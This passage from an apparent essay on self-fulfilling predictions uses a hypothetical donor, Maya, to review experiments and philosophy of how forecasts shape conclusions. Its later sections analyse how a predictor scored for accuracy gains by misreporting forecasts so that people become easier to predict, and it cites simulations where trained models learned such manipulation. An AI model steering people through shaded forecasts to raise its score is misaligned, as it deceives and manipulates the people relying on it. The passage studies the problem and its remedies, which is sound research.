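The largest drop was among people who did not see a prediction. In one part of the experiment, another person tried the AI tool and decided whether participants would get its forecasts. Participants who learned that this person had found the tool unhelpful, and that they would therefore get no forecast, sent about 29%. That was roughly 7 percentage points less than people who were told only that they would not get one. Gorny and colleagues suggest that these participants were punishing treatment they felt was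 unkind. Whatever their reason, people can react to the way someone withholds a prediction, so an experimenter who wants to measure what people do without one has to be careful about how they withhold it.

### Lasting changes and real decisions

A change in someone's considered judgment has to last longer than ten minutes. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) is unusual in checking participants' attitudes again after a week. People on a Swedish university campus rated how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to put the national government back in charge of schools. A tablet then showed them four of their answers to discuss, with two secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the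 altered ones and accepted the rest as their own.

The researchers ran this experiment twice, with 140 and then 232 people. In a paper survey minutes later, the altered answers had moved people's opinions by about 12 or 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These figures compare altered answers with untouched ones, and the altered answers include those that people corrected.

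The change looks much larger among opinions where people accepted the alteration. A week later, 41% of those opinions in the first experiment and 47% in the second had moved to the other side of the scale, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered opinions. But people tended to accept alterations to opinions they were already unsure about, so part of that gap reflects which alterations they accepted.

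Strandberg and colleagues also asked half the participants to explain the answers on the screen. When participants accepted an altered answer, their opinions moved about 10 points further on the first retest if they had given reasons. This could matter a great deal for Maya, who has a year to come up with reasons for whatever she has heard. She might also notice during that year that she doesn't agree, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger. It also used a false record of what people had already said, which is harder to dispute than a forecast of what they will say later.

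Talking with an AI system can temporarily shift people's priorities, even if the system predicts nothing. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner likes the present one. Most first discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed AI-written text. The people who had talked with an AI gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which they handled without AI.

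Some shifts last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot changed people's moral judgments for two weeks. The chatbot had instructions to change those judgments, and neutral chats had no such effect.

Most of these tasks concern strangers or small sums of money. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 about a decision they actually faced, often about study, work or moving to another city. Some then talked for at least seven minutes with an AI-generated version of themselves, thirty years older, that had taken one of the two options. It had their aged face and a copy of their voice. Of those who met only the self that had taken the first option, 18.4% switched to that option, compared with 8.1% of a control group that thought the decision over in their usual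 way. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The effect was clearer among people who met both future selves, of whom 34.2% changed their minds, compared with 10.8% of the control group.

This experiment is the closest in subject matter to Maya's year. But the future selves described how well a choice had turned out, not which choice the person would reach after thinking about it, and the researchers presented them as simulations, not forecasts. They also recorded the new preferences straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how many of those who switched would have switched back.

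### How far apart the self-consistent outcomes could be

These results put a rough limit on how much the three views could differ. If a higher forecast never makes a person less likely to endorse something, every fixed point must lie between her reactions to forecasts of 0 and 1. For Maya these reactions are 0.1 and 0.9, which leaves plenty of room for three separate outcomes. If we treat the two flat statements in Study 2 by Chan and colleagues as forecasts of 0 and 1, the reactions are 0.40 and 0.56. That group could still have several fixed points, but they would all be within 16 points of one another. For the AI assessments in Study 3 the gap is only 3 points, and for the supposed psychologists it is 18.

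The results of the political experiment were similar. The tablet moved each altered answer by about 50 points on average. People's opinions moved in the same direction by about a quarter of that distance at first, and by between a tenth and a seventh of it a week later. Suppose Maya would answer 0.4 if no forecast were announced, and would likewise move a quarter of the way from there toward any forecast she heard. A forecast of 0.4 would leave her at 0.4, and no other forecast would be self-consistent. Both of the first two views would then give 0.4, and the third view's set would contain only 0.4.

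This is a weak reason to think that cases like Maya's are uncommon, because people in these experiments had little or no evidence that the predictor was any good. An AI system that had correctly forecast Maya's opinions for years could influence her much more. In discussing their own results, Gorny and colleagues similarly expect more accurate and more precise forecasts to have larger effects.

### What a group can't reveal about one person

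The other reason for caution is that all of these figures are averages. Maya can hear only one prediction first. Telling her the opposite a year later wouldn't show how she would have reacted to hearing that first, because by then she has spent a year thinking about the original prediction. Experimenters therefore have to compare people who heard different predictions, which gives them the average reaction function of a group.

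An average can hide very strong reactions. Suppose half of a group always does what it is told it will do, and the other half always does the reverse. Half the group will then endorse the plan whether everyone hears "you will endorse it" or "you will reject it", though it will be a different half each time. An experimenter comparing the averages would see no effect. Yet each person in the first half would have two self-consistent verdicts, and each person in the second half would have none.

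An average with several fixed points also doesn't show that any one person has them. Suppose that 10% of a group always endorse the plan and 10% never do. Each of the others endorses it only if the announced probability is above a personal threshold, and the thresholds cluster around one half. With the right spread of thresholds, the group follows Maya's curve exactly, so a forecaster could correctly announce 0.146, 0.5 or 0.854 to everyone. But none of those numbers is right for any single member. A person with a threshold has two self-consistent forecasts, 0 and 1.

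Researchers could learn more about individuals by giving each participant forecasts on many questions, with the numbers chosen at random. This would show whether someone generally goes along with predictions or resists them. The result would still be an average over questions, though, and the same person might defer to a forecast about jokes but resist one about her money.

### A test for several fixed points

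None of the experiments described here shows that the same person could have reached either of two lasting conclusions. A better test would be to recruit people who are undecided about something that matters to them, such as making a large regular donation, and tell them different, randomly assigned probabilities that they will endorse it. Other participants would hear no prediction. Everyone would then have months to think, with the same access to information.

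Responses to two of the announced numbers, 30% and 70%, could be enough to show that a group has several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose that fewer than 30% of the people who hear "30%" go on to endorse the donation, and more than 70% of those who hear "70%" do. The group's reaction curve is then below the diagonal at 30% and above it at 70%. Because the curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it, it must meet the diagonal at least three times if it is continuous, and each meeting point is a self-consistent forecast. Researchers would want to test other numbers as well, because a curve can have several crossings without showing this pattern at 30% and 70%.

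The trial would have to be large. Among people like Maya, 27.3% of those who hear "30%" would endorse the plan, less than 3 points below the forecast. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need a little over 2,000 people in that group and as many in the group that hears "70%". This is far more than any of the studies above had, and each person would have to stay in touch for months.

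The participants who don't hear a prediction should form two groups, one that knows a hidden prediction exists and one for which nobody has made a prediction. Naito and Shirado's results suggest that these groups could behave differently. If an AI system delivers the forecasts in conversation, both groups need an equally long conversation without a forecast, because talking with an AI can itself shift people's priorities. With a preliminary round of forecasts about smaller questions, researchers could identify people who tend to follow predictions and people who tend to defy them, then analyze them separately so that their responses don't cancel out.

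Avoiding deception is harder. Most of the experiments above deceived participants and told them afterwards, which is more troubling when people have spent months on a serious decision. But if participants know that their number was picked at random, they will presumably ignore it. One compromise is to build several real forecasting models that disagree, and randomly assign each person to see one model's forecast. Every participant would then get a genuine prediction, although researchers could use only numbers that some model had produced.

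The last step is to retest everyone six months later. After recording people's conclusions, the researchers would reveal how they had chosen the forecasts and give all the groups the same arguments, including those that had persuaded people in each group. If the groups' answers had converged by the retest, that would suggest that the forecasts had acted as anchors and their effect had faded, much as the effect of the altered political answers fell by more than a third within a week. The effect would be harder to explain as anchoring if people who had heard "30%" still disagreed with people who had heard "70%", even though they all knew they could easily have heard the other number.

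## Is a conclusion still the person's own if the prediction helped bring it about?

Suppose the gap in such a trial never closes. A defender of the first view will say that a lasting difference between people who heard "30%" and people who heard "70%" can't reflect what they value, since only the forecasts differed. Defenders of the other two views can answer that everyone thought for months, saw the same arguments and still stands by their conclusion, and that nobody forms values in isolation.

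### Whether she will and whether to

Maya can ask whether she will give away half her income, and she can ask whether to do it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates these questions by the reasons that bear on each. The first depends on evidence about Maya, which anyone could use. The second depends on what counts for or against giving, such as how much good the charities do and what she would have to go without. Similarly, a player who predicts that she will lose a match and a player who decides to throw it both expect to lose, but for different reasons.

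The case against letting a prediction influence Maya is that a forecast is evidence only about what she will conclude. If she endorses the plan because a predictor told her she would, she has treated that evidence as a reason to give, and nothing about the charities or her own needs supports her conclusion. The forecast's coming true doesn't support it either. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) describes a patient, Chris, whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Chris dies, which makes the prediction true whether or not further treatment would have led to a significant recovery. His death is no evidence that the prognosis was right, and Maya's endorsement would likewise be no evidence that her values favored giving.

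Hieronymi doesn't think predictions always contaminate decisions, though. She imagines a woman whose best friend or therapist is confident that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts them and believes she will, but she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as they expect her to. She gradually comes to see them that way and decides for those reasons. A person can evidently believe a forecast and still base her conclusion on the reasons for it. The argument against influence therefore applies only where the forecast replaced a reason.

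White (2020), in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, tries to distinguish coping responsibly with an expected failing from merely acquiescing in it. White describes a friend who has come into a lot of money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only making a prediction. In another of White's examples, which Hieronymi discusses, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he decides he may as well do it now and impress the popular crowd. In a variant, he reveals the secret now because he would otherwise let it out when it would do more damage. White objects only to the first Pierre, who uses his own weakness to get a benefit he would have to give up if he were stronger.

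Suppose Maya hears that she will probably reject the plan. If she books an expensive holiday because she thinks the charities were never going to get the money anyway, she is reasoning like the first Pierre. If she instead sets up a small monthly donation while she is still willing, she is closer to the second.

### MacKay on predictions that nobody has to believe

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to studying the brain, argued in 1960 that people are not unconditionally committed to believing predictions of their own choices. MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, explains that assent is unconditional when accepting the theory and data behind a claim logically commits people to the claim, whether they like it or not. For example, anyone who accepts celestial mechanics and the astronomers' data is committed to the predicted dates of future eclipses.

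The argument, as Tinker sets it out in *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy*, assumes that every belief corresponds to some physical state of the brain, and that a scientist with complete knowledge of a woman's brain predicts its state in the near future. An onlooker would be right to believe the prediction and wrong to disbelieve it. The woman would be wrong to believe it, because believing it would change the brain state it describes. The scientist can adjust the prediction to allow for her believing it. She would then be right to believe it, but not wrong to disbelieve it, because it is correct only if she believes it.

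Maya's numbers fit this well. The unadjusted 0.4 is right for onlookers and slightly too high once she believes it. The adjusted 0.854 is right if she trusts the predictor. But if she dismisses it entirely as a sales pitch, her chance stays at 0.4, so she was right to dismiss it too. MacKay's earlier article *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* concludes that a prediction becomes "merely an invitation to choose how to act" once someone offers it to the person concerned. Someone who hears that she is about to choose porridge over prunes can go along with it or not, and either way she has made up her own mind. By this reasoning, Maya's conclusion is her own whichever number she heard, because the number did not oblige her to reach it.

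MacKay's argument covers fewer cases than he thought. Any new belief makes a complete description of a brain out of date, but a forecast of a single choice leaves out nearly all of that detail, so it can stay accurate. If Maya would endorse the plan whatever she heard, and whether or not she believed it, then she should accept the forecast "you will endorse it" as readily as the predicted date of an eclipse.

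Tinker also reports an objection from the philosopher William Hasker. A predictor that will tell Maya its prediction can allow for her hearing and believing it, and then it isn't really in her power to make the prediction false. MacKay replied that Hasker was confusing what a person is psychologically able to do with what she is rationally obliged to believe. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help Maya much. If she trusts the predictor completely and hears only 0.854, she doesn't know that she would have been equally correct to disbelieve it, so the prediction still influenced her even though she had no obligation to believe it. MacKay's argument is a reason to hold her responsible for her conclusion, as he intended, but a much weaker reason to treat that conclusion as a guide to what she valued.

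### Velleman on beliefs that make themselves true

David Velleman's "Epistemic Freedom" (1989) holds that agents may believe any of several things about what they will do next, because whichever belief they form will make itself true. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains this with Tamsin, who has some motive to go to bed and some to stay up reading. Velleman thinks that she also has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she does it. This desire may be enough to tip the balance toward whichever act she expects to do. Her decision is the belief that brings about its own truth. In a passage that Holton quotes in *Free Will XV*, Velleman calls a future "epistemically open" if there is no one way that we must describe it in order to be right. Maya's future is open in this sense even to a predictor that knows everything about her.

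This seems to help defenders of self-consistent conclusions. If ordinary decisions are beliefs that make themselves true, a conclusion isn't suspect merely because expecting it helped produce it. Tamsin's existing motives also limit what she can bring about this way, since believing she will go to bed won't get her there if she hardly wants to go. Similarly, a forecast might lead Maya only to conclusions she was already somewhat inclined toward.

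But in one of Velleman's own examples, a doctor can predict where a nurse will take a patient and be right whatever he says, within reason, because the nurse will act on it. The doctor is epistemically free, although the nurse carries out the action. When a predictor could accurately announce any of three numbers and Maya conforms to the one announced, the predictor is in the doctor's position and she is in the nurse's. To have the freedom herself, she would at least need to know that the other forecasts would also have come true.

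Fernandes objects that such beliefs are justified only after people have formed them. Once Tamsin believes she will stay up, she has evidence that she will, because she knows her belief will make itself true. She doesn't have that evidence beforehand, so it can't justify forming the belief. In the same way, 0.854 is well supported once Maya has accepted it, but that support gave her no reason to accept it over 0.146. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that in such cases people ought to believe whatever would be best if true. That is good advice for someone about to jump a chasm, but Maya can't use it, because she is spending the year finding out which conclusion would be best.

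Fernandes prefers theories on which people seem free partly because they don't yet know what they will decide. In Isaac Levi's version, a person can deliberate only among options that her beliefs leave open. A forecast of 0.854 leaves both of Maya's options open, but if she fully believed a flat "you will endorse it", she would have nothing left to deliberate about. That would be a serious objection to announcing verdicts. Hieronymi answers that deciding is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, whether or not the person is certain of the outcome. Someone with a 30% chance of an illness that nothing can prevent has no decision to make about it, even though she doesn't know whether she will get it. Someone who is certain that she will marry her partner still has to decide to do so. Hearing a confident forecast probably doesn't stop people from deliberating altogether, and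 Hieronymi's examples show why it need not.

### Evidence, pressure and attention

Whether a conclusion is still the person's own seems to depend on how the forecast influenced it. Maya could treat the forecast as evidence about her values or feel pressure to match or defy it, or it could change what she notices while she thinks.

A prediction can change a person's conclusion by giving them evidence. A therapist who has watched Maya give up one luxury after another without missing it may know better than she does how little money matters to her. If the therapist predicts that she will endorse the plan, Maya learns something relevant to whether she should give, since that depends partly on what she would miss.

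A forecast is evidence about a person's values only if the forecaster would have said something else had her values been different. Suppose Maya thinks it equally likely that a year of unaided thought would lead her to favor a plan or oppose it. If a predictor that gets such questions right nine times out of ten tells her "you would endorse it", she should raise her estimate that she would favor it to 90%. If a different predictor says this to everyone, she should stay at 50%. Among people who endorse whatever they are told they would endorse, both predictors' forecasts will come true every time.

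A predictor that uses a rule to pick one self-consistent forecast is an intermediate case. It might start from her chance of endorsing the plan without hearing a forecast, follow the corrections from there, and tell her 0.146. All she can learn about that unaided chance is that it was below 50%. If the predictor also tells her that the chance was 0.4 and which other forecasts would have come true, its choice of 0.146 adds nothing to what she knows about her values. Any remaining difference between what she concludes after hearing 0.146 and what she concludes after hearing 0.854 must have some other cause.

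Influence through evidence is therefore compatible with the second and third views, but the evidence won't support several conclusions once Maya understands where the forecast came from. On the first view, the forecast can count as advice, but there is a reason to leave it out of the target. The forecaster mostly relies on considerations that Maya would weigh anyway, so including the forecast would count them twice. This reason doesn't apply if the forecaster knows something about Maya that she would never have discovered. Neither side has to defend the influence of misread evidence, such as the anchoring that Bauer and Gill suspected in their investment games, because reflective endorsement is supposed to involve fewer errors.

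A conclusion is harder to defend as the person's own when the prediction brought it about through pressure. Scriven, in *Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes people who care more about proving a predictor wrong than about what they could gain by choosing on the merits, and thinks this is common in cards, business, love and war. If Maya gives her money away to prove a prediction of 0.146 wrong, or because she would be ashamed to fall short of 0.854, she hasn't judged that giving is worthwhile.

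The usual reply is that people form their values under other people's expectations all the time. Parents who assume their daughter will own up when she breaks something help to make her honest, and nobody thinks that her honesty at forty belongs to them. That is right, but by then she presumably has her own reasons for being honest and would stay honest with nobody watching. We can test Maya's conclusion in the same way, by asking whether she would keep it if the predictor withdrew its forecast or admitted that it had picked the number at random. On the second and third views, her conclusion can count if she would keep it and could give reasons for it, but it should not count if she would drop it. On the first view, it counts only if she would have reached it without the forecast.

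Changes in what Maya notices are much easier to accept. If a forecast irritates her into checking the charities' records, she is moved by what she finds there, which bears directly on whether to give. Discussing chance events in the brain, MacKay notes that people making a difficult decision, such as choosing a career, consciously consider only some of the facts they know. He says a choice based on those facts would be no less rational if chance determined which ones got their attention. The same should hold if a forecast determined it. The first view can't easily object, because it accepts whatever Maya concludes on her own, even if that depends on which leaflet she happened to pick up first.

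Unlike a leaflet, a forecast may lead someone who expects to endorse the plan to look for reasons to endorse it. Every fact she finds is then true and relevant, but the selection is one-sided. The remedy is to show the Maya who heard "endorse" what she would have noticed after hearing "reject", and vice versa. If she then changes her mind, her first conclusion depended on what she had missed. If she would keep whichever conclusion she had reached, even after seeing everything, little remains of the first view's objection except that a forecast was involved.

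### Rosati's doubts about a neutral judge

Even a fully informed Maya may not be able to look at both outcomes and tell us which one was really hers. The philosopher Connie Rosati doubted in 1995 that anyone could occupy such a position. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, contrasts two choices. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes as they were. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means developing sensibilities or suppressing them, and a normal person needs the right sensibilities to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

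Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the argument applies only to theories that require the adviser to know everything about the options. It might not apply to an adviser who knew as much as the person is capable of knowing. Maya's outcomes also differ much less than Rosati's two lives, since they result from a single year, and a patient friend could probably understand both. The doubt becomes more serious if a forecast sends her into ten years of aid work. It also applies to the first view, because the Maya who never heard a forecast is no more neutral than the others. She too has sensibilities, formed during a year in which the subject may hardly have come up.

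Rosati's other argument is that a person may not care what her informed self wants. Someone without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an adviser who has it, just as a person who hates chocolate needn't order the pie that an imaginary self who loves chocolate would choose. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) gives a related case in which a fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the information permits but doesn't require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. From the actual person's perspective, that would be unreasonable. Shemmer holds that advice is an imposition unless it can be justified, at least in principle, to the person or to someone she has good reason to trust. If the arguments about giving permit either conclusion, neither the Maya who gives nor the Maya who refuses can tell an undecided Maya that she ought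 to do the same.

### Would she endorse having been told?

One proposed remedy is to count a self-consistent conclusion only if the person, on reflection, would also endorse having heard the prediction that led to it. This excludes some bad influence. For example, if Maya realizes that she gave her money away out of shame and wishes she had never heard the prediction, her endorsement of giving it away doesn't count.

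But both conclusions can pass. Suppose either prediction would be self-fulfilling for Maya. If she hears "you will endorse it", she visits two of the charities, is impressed and endorses the plan. She is glad she heard the prediction, because she would otherwise have kept putting off the visits. If she hears "you will reject it", she goes through her finances to find out why, realizes that her father will soon need paid care, and rejects the plan. She is glad she heard that prediction too, because she might otherwise have promised money that he needs. Suppose also that, in each case, learning what she would have discovered in the other wouldn't change her mind. After the visits she would think her father could manage with less help, and after going through her finances she would think he comes first.

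Her attitudes can combine in four ways:

| After hearing "endorse", she is | After hearing "reject", she is | Conclusions that count |
|---|---|---|
| glad to have heard it | glad to have heard it | both |
| glad to have heard it | sorry to have heard it | "endorse" |
| sorry to have heard it | glad to have heard it | "reject" |
| sorry to have heard it | sorry to have heard it | neither |

Asking for Maya's approval at the start of the year, before either announcement has affected her values, doesn't rule out the first row. Hieronymi imagines paying neuroscientists to make sure she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. Hieronymi already wanted to take the walks, so her advance approval favors one particular decision. Maya can also agree in advance to hear a forecast, but if she has no settled wish for either verdict, her agreement covers both.

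The test also misses any influence that causes the person to approve of it. If hearing forecasts makes Maya enjoy being led, she will be glad that someone led her. Designers could require that she approve while knowing fully how the forecast affected her, including that the opposite forecast would also have come true. That would exclude more cases, though probably not the one with the charities and her father, where she can explain each conclusion without mentioning the forecast.

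The test also gives no reason to prefer announcing a prediction to staying silent. If Maya had heard nothing and later learned that the predictor could have announced its prediction, she might be just as glad that it hadn't.

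## Which conclusion a predictor picks when it is scored for accuracy

Suppose both of Maya's conclusions count as her own and the designers never choose between them. The predictor still has to give her a forecast. If its developers trained it by scoring its forecasts for accuracy, that scoring can determine which conclusion she reaches, even though nobody intended it to.

The developers could use the same reward as for the counterfactual oracle, minus the squared error. Forecasters call it the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. If Maya's probability of endorsing the plan is q, a forecast of p has the expected score

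−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for a wrong forecast. The second depends only on how unpredictable Maya is, and it is worst when q is 0.5. If the forecast can't influence her, the predictor can't change the second term, so it scores best by forecasting honestly (p = q). If she hears the forecast, q becomes g(p), and the predictor can also improve its score by making her easier to predict.

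### Maya's scores

| Announced p | Resulting probability g(p) | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.005 | 0.092 | −0.097 |
| 0.146 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.382 | 0.0003 | 0.236 | −0.236 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.854 | 0.854 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.968 | 0.898 | 0.005 | 0.092 | −0.097 |

When the two stable fixed points have the same score, any slight bias decides which of two opposite conclusions the predictor picks. If Maya gives the predictor 95% credence, her lower stable point scores −0.148 and her upper one −0.169, so the best honest forecast is that she will probably reject the plan. The lower point scores better only because her unannounced 0.4 still has a little weight, which makes rejection slightly easier to predict than endorsement. For the startup founder, 0.1 and 0.9 both score −0.09, so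 the score gives a predictor no basis for choosing between them, even though the choice affects whether her company fails.

The predictor scores higher than it would at either stable point by telling Maya 0.032, which makes the true probability 0.102, or by telling her the mirror image, 0.968. Suppose it starts from the honest 0.146 and lowers its report by 0.01. The resulting error reduces its score by about 0.00002, but Maya also becomes more likely to reject the plan and so easier to predict, which raises the score by about 0.004. Lowering the report further keeps raising the score until the report reaches about 0.032, below which the added error outweighs the added predictability. Even a flat "you will reject it", which is wrong one time in ten, scores −0.1, higher than any honest forecast.

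Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with more at stake. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under the Brier score, which doesn't account for depositors' losses, the 10% and 90% forecasts both score −0.09. Announcing that a run is certain raises its probability to 94.6% and scores −0.054, higher than any other forecast.

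### How far the best report strays

The best-scoring report can be dishonest even when there is only one fixed point. For the Maya who gives the predictor half her credence, the only self-consistent outcome is 0.379, but the best-scoring report is about 0.17, which makes the true probability 0.28. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a proper rule under which no other report ties with the honest one. They also show that the best report is almost never honest. If one draws a smooth reaction function at random from a broad family, the probability is zero that a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 gets the highest score.

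The size of the misreport follows from how these rules work. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast of p. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). A rule is strictly proper if G curves upward everywhere and the expected score for announcing p, when the truth is q, is

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

This is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. The line is below the curve everywhere else, so if q is fixed, honesty wins. Now replace q with g(p) and look for the best p by setting the derivative to zero:

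p − g(p) = g′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the gap between the report and the truth. For the Brier score, the right side is the slope of Maya's reaction function times the report's distance from one half. When the report is 0.032, the slope is 0.15 and the distance is 0.468, which gives the gap of 0.07 in the table. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version, in the form of an upper bound, that also covers forecasts with more than two outcomes.

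The bound implies that the distortion is small for people who react weakly to forecasts. Suppose a person's outcome would be 0.4 with no forecast announced, and the person moves a quarter of the way toward any forecast, roughly as people's political opinions moved in the experiment with altered answers. The best-scoring forecast is then 0.35, which moves the actual outcome to 0.3875. The predictor still shades its forecast to make the person more predictable, but the effect is small. It will be larger if people trust AI systems more than they trusted those experimenters.

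The best report also depends on the scoring rule. Language models are standardly trained with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Under this rule, the best report to Maya is about 0.064, and the resulting true probability is about 0.109. The report is closer to honest than 0.032, but it is still a large understatement.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested the Brier score on 948 randomly generated reaction functions with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring report and the truth (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10. These were simple linear functions, so the problem isn't confined to odd cases, but it could be larger or smaller with real people.

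### A rule that nearly restores honesty

By the formula, choosing a G that makes the ratio G′/G″ tiny keeps the best report close to the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential, G′(p) = e^(Kp), which makes the ratio 1/K at every p, so a large K makes the gap small. Maya's slope never exceeds 1.2, so K = 120 keeps the gap within 0.01.

The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously. With K = 120, the rule penalizes a small error about 485 million times as heavily when the truth is two thirds as when it is one half. A system trained with such a rule might learn almost nothing about cases near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

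The repaired rule also breaks Maya's tie. This exponential G rises with p, so it favors the highest fixed point. The best report to Maya is then about 0.865, which makes the truth 0.860. The mirror-image rule would favor the lowest fixed point. A designer who picked either rule only to get honest forecasts would also have decided whether she gives away half her income. The middle fixed point can never score highest under a strictly proper rule, because a curve that bends upward is always higher at one of the outer points than in between.

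With three or more outcomes, even this repair fails. Suppose Maya can endorse the plan, reject it or put off the decision. Different honest forecasts can then earn the same score, and the predictor can switch its report from one to another. For every proper scoring rule, the proof constructs a person for whom such a misreport shifts the real probabilities enough to raise the score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it. The misreport also has a minimum size, which is proportional to how strongly people can react.

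### When even a conditional forecast is unsafe

A predictor can score better by misreporting a conditional forecast, even when the forecast doesn't change the correct answer. Suppose Maya is certain to endorse the plan if she reviews the charities' records and has a 50% chance of endorsing it if she doesn't. She distrusts certainty, so she reviews them only if the predictor puts her chance of endorsing after a review at 90% or less. The honest forecast is 100% with a review and 50% without. Given that forecast, she skips the review, and the predictor's expected score is −0.25. If the predictor says 90% with a review, she reviews the records and endorses the plan, and the predictor scores −0.01.

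Boeken and colleagues generalize cases with this structure into an impossibility theorem. It covers any rule that scores a conditional forecast only against the one outcome that follows and that sometimes scores a wrong forecast of something easy above a right forecast of something hard. The Brier score does this, as the example shows. For every such rule, a forecast could influence its condition in a way that makes lying score better than honesty. Lying may not score better with every person, but no rule of this type is safe without some knowledge of how people respond.

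They offer two ways out. One is to reward the predictor according to how well things turn out for the person who acts on the forecast, provided that person always takes the action that looks best given the forecast. Since this alone gives the predictor no reason to get the exact probability right, they add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worth recommending. This would suit the founder, whose aim is fixed, but not Maya, who is still working out what would count as turning out well. If the predictor's reward depended on whether she was glad of its forecast, and people are glad of forecasts that favor the verdict they reach, then a flat "you will endorse it" would please 900 in every thousand people like her, and so would a flat "you will reject it".

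The other way out is to score only the error and ignore the unpredictability. This takes more than one outcome. Suppose n people hear the same forecast f and a share r of them endorse the plan. The penalty is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in r, so on average the penalty equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The predictor no longer gains by making people more predictable, and the 0.032 report now does worse than an honest one. But 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854 all have an expected penalty of zero. The predictor therefore becomes honest but has no reason to choose one fixed point over another, so its choice will depend on whatever else shaped it. The method also needs at least two people with the same reactions, and Maya is a single person who can be asked only once.

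### Audits and rivals

Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds an audit, with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the probability before the forecast was made. Combined with a proper scoring rule, the audit reduces the distortion but removes it only in special cases, such as even odds. For the person who moves a quarter of the way toward the forecast, a penalty of 4.5 times the squared distance raises the forecaster's best report from 0.35 to 0.395. The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. In a second model, where confident forecasts push the true probability back toward one half, forecasters gain by reporting less confidence than they have.

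Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule, paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audit. The forecaster then only has to avoid the fine, and does best by reporting exactly the probability that held before the forecast. For Maya that is 0.4, the probability when she hears no forecast. The audit therefore leads back to the target of the first view, with the same difficulties, rather than to one of her fixed points. It also requires an auditor who can tell how far the forecast is from a probability that nobody observes directly. Chan concedes this and adds that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. Records of people who heard no forecast could supply that probability, but a developer who had them could train the predictor on them directly, as in the counterfactual oracle.

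Competition between forecasters is another possibility. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers someone who asks for a forecast of what each possible action would lead to before choosing one. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. A lone forecaster gets a better score by claiming that the first has only a 20% chance, because the person then picks the second, whose result is easier to predict. The person never tries the first plan, so the lie isn't discovered.

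Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the person toward a more predictable action, because doing so raises both scores equally. If both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the person believes the more favorable forecast for each action, then in every equilibrium the person takes the best action and both forecasters report honestly on it. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions alike, all outcomes alike and both forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

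In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models in a way that let them raise their scores by influencing which actions people took. Models without a rival became more accurate about the actions people took and much less accurate about the others, and the value of people's choices stopped improving. When rival models were given zero-sum scores, that value kept rising. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

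These results don't carry over to telling Maya what she will conclude, because in Hudson's setting forecasts change which action someone takes but not what would follow from each action. Suppose Maya hears two predictors and responds to the average of their forecasts. If both say 0.146, both are right. If one switches to "you will certainly endorse it", the average rises to 0.573 and her probability to 0.587. Both forecasts are now badly wrong, but the predictor that switched is closer and wins by about 0.024. Competition therefore removes the reward for making Maya predictable but rewards a predictor for pulling her away from its rival's forecast.

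### Training that ignores its own influence

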